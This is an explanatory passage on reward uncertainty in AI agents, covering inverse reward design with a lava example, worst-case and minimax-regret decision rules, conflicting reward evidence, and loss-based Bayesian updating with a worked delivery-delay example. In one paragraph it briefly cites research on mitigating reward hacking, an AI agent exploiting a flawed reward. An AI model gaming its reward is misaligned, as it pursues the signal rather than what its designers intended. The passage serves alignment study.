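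"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training environment contains none. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the stated reward gives the agent no information about lava, and its posterior over lava's reward is the same as its prior.

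The agent still needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Suppose each step loses the agent 1 point, and crossing a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour around the lava takes six. Because the lava is worth zero on average, the direct route has an expected reward of −4, compared with −6 for the detour, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the uncertainty has no effect on a single plan. They use a worst-case rule instead. In the worst case the direct route is worth −14 and the detour is still worth −6, so the agent takes the detour.

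They tested this in a simulated grid where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each cell and had not been told that lava was a separate category. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The other robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

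The same caution would make the agent avoid an unfamiliar cell that contained a pot of gold, so asking the designer would be better. In the example above, an agent that knew the value of lava would earn −6, −4 or +6, an average of −1.3, so the answer is worth 2.7 steps. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the idea of questioning the designer.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose route A earns 10 points under one candidate reward and 2 under another, while route B earns 6 and 5. If the agent measures rewards relative to route A, B could be 4 points worse, so the agent chooses A. Relative to route B, A could be 3 points worse, so it chooses B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

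Minimax regret does not depend on each candidate's arbitrary zero, because it compares each route with the best one under the same candidate. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to sets of decision problems that can have different rewards. Minimax regret still depends on each candidate's arbitrary unit. If route A has a worst regret of 3 and route B has one of 4, the agent should choose A, but doubling every reward under the second candidate raises A's worst regret to 6, and the agent should then choose B.

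### When the evidence about the goal is wrong

Inverse reward design works only if the agent's prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and assumed that designers make random rather than systematic errors. Ruling out candidate rewards can make the true reward easier to identify, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this helps only if the true reward has not been ruled out.

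Two sources of evidence about a goal may conflict. Suppose a physician's stated preferences imply a cost ratio of about 5, past decisions imply about 20, and the analyst believes each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives an estimate of 10, apparently accurate to within a factor of 1.14, although neither source supports 10. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, argue that an agent should treat such a conflict as a sign that at least one source is unreliable and consider a wider range of reward functions. Their method did well in a small simulated environment. They found that every method must trade caution against full use of the evidence, since an agent that keeps too many possibilities open learns little from either source.

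Other methods try to correct the reward while the agent is learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong, which requires a way to identify them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences between pairs of behaviours to repair the stated reward. The method's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. This guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's errors follow a particular random pattern.

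### Updating through a loss when the model is wrong

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, and the model behind it may be wrong. With enough data, the posterior settles on the parameter values that fit best by the logarithmic score, which may not be the values that lead to the best decision. For example, an agent that fits a normal distribution to delivery times will become certain of their mean. If its loss is absolute error and a few deliveries are extremely late, its best prediction is the median, which could be much lower.

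Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss ℓ(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x:

p(θ | x) ∝ e^(−wℓ(θ, x)) p(θ)

For the median, ℓ is the distance |x − θ|. The losses from separate observations add up, so updating on one delivery at a time gives the same result as updating on all of them at once. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1.

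With any other loss, someone has to choose w, which sets how quickly the agent learns. Suppose the median delay is either 0 or 2 days, with equal prior probabilities. The delays of ten deliveries differ from 0 by a total of 14 days and from 2 by a total of 10 days, so the posterior odds of 2 against 0 are e^(4w) to 1.

| w | Probability that the median is 2 days |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
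| 1 | 98% |

A likelihood has a natural scale because its probabilities have to add up to 1, but a loss measured in days does not. Recording the same delays in hours multiplies every loss by 24, so the agent would have to divide w by 24 to keep the same posterior.

One can choose w so that the agent's 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time, or so that the agent best predicts data it has not yet used. These aims can give different values of w, and statisticians have not agreed on which to use. A buyer who will change suppliers only if there is at least a 90% chance that the median delay is 2 days would change at w = 1, but not at w = 0.25.
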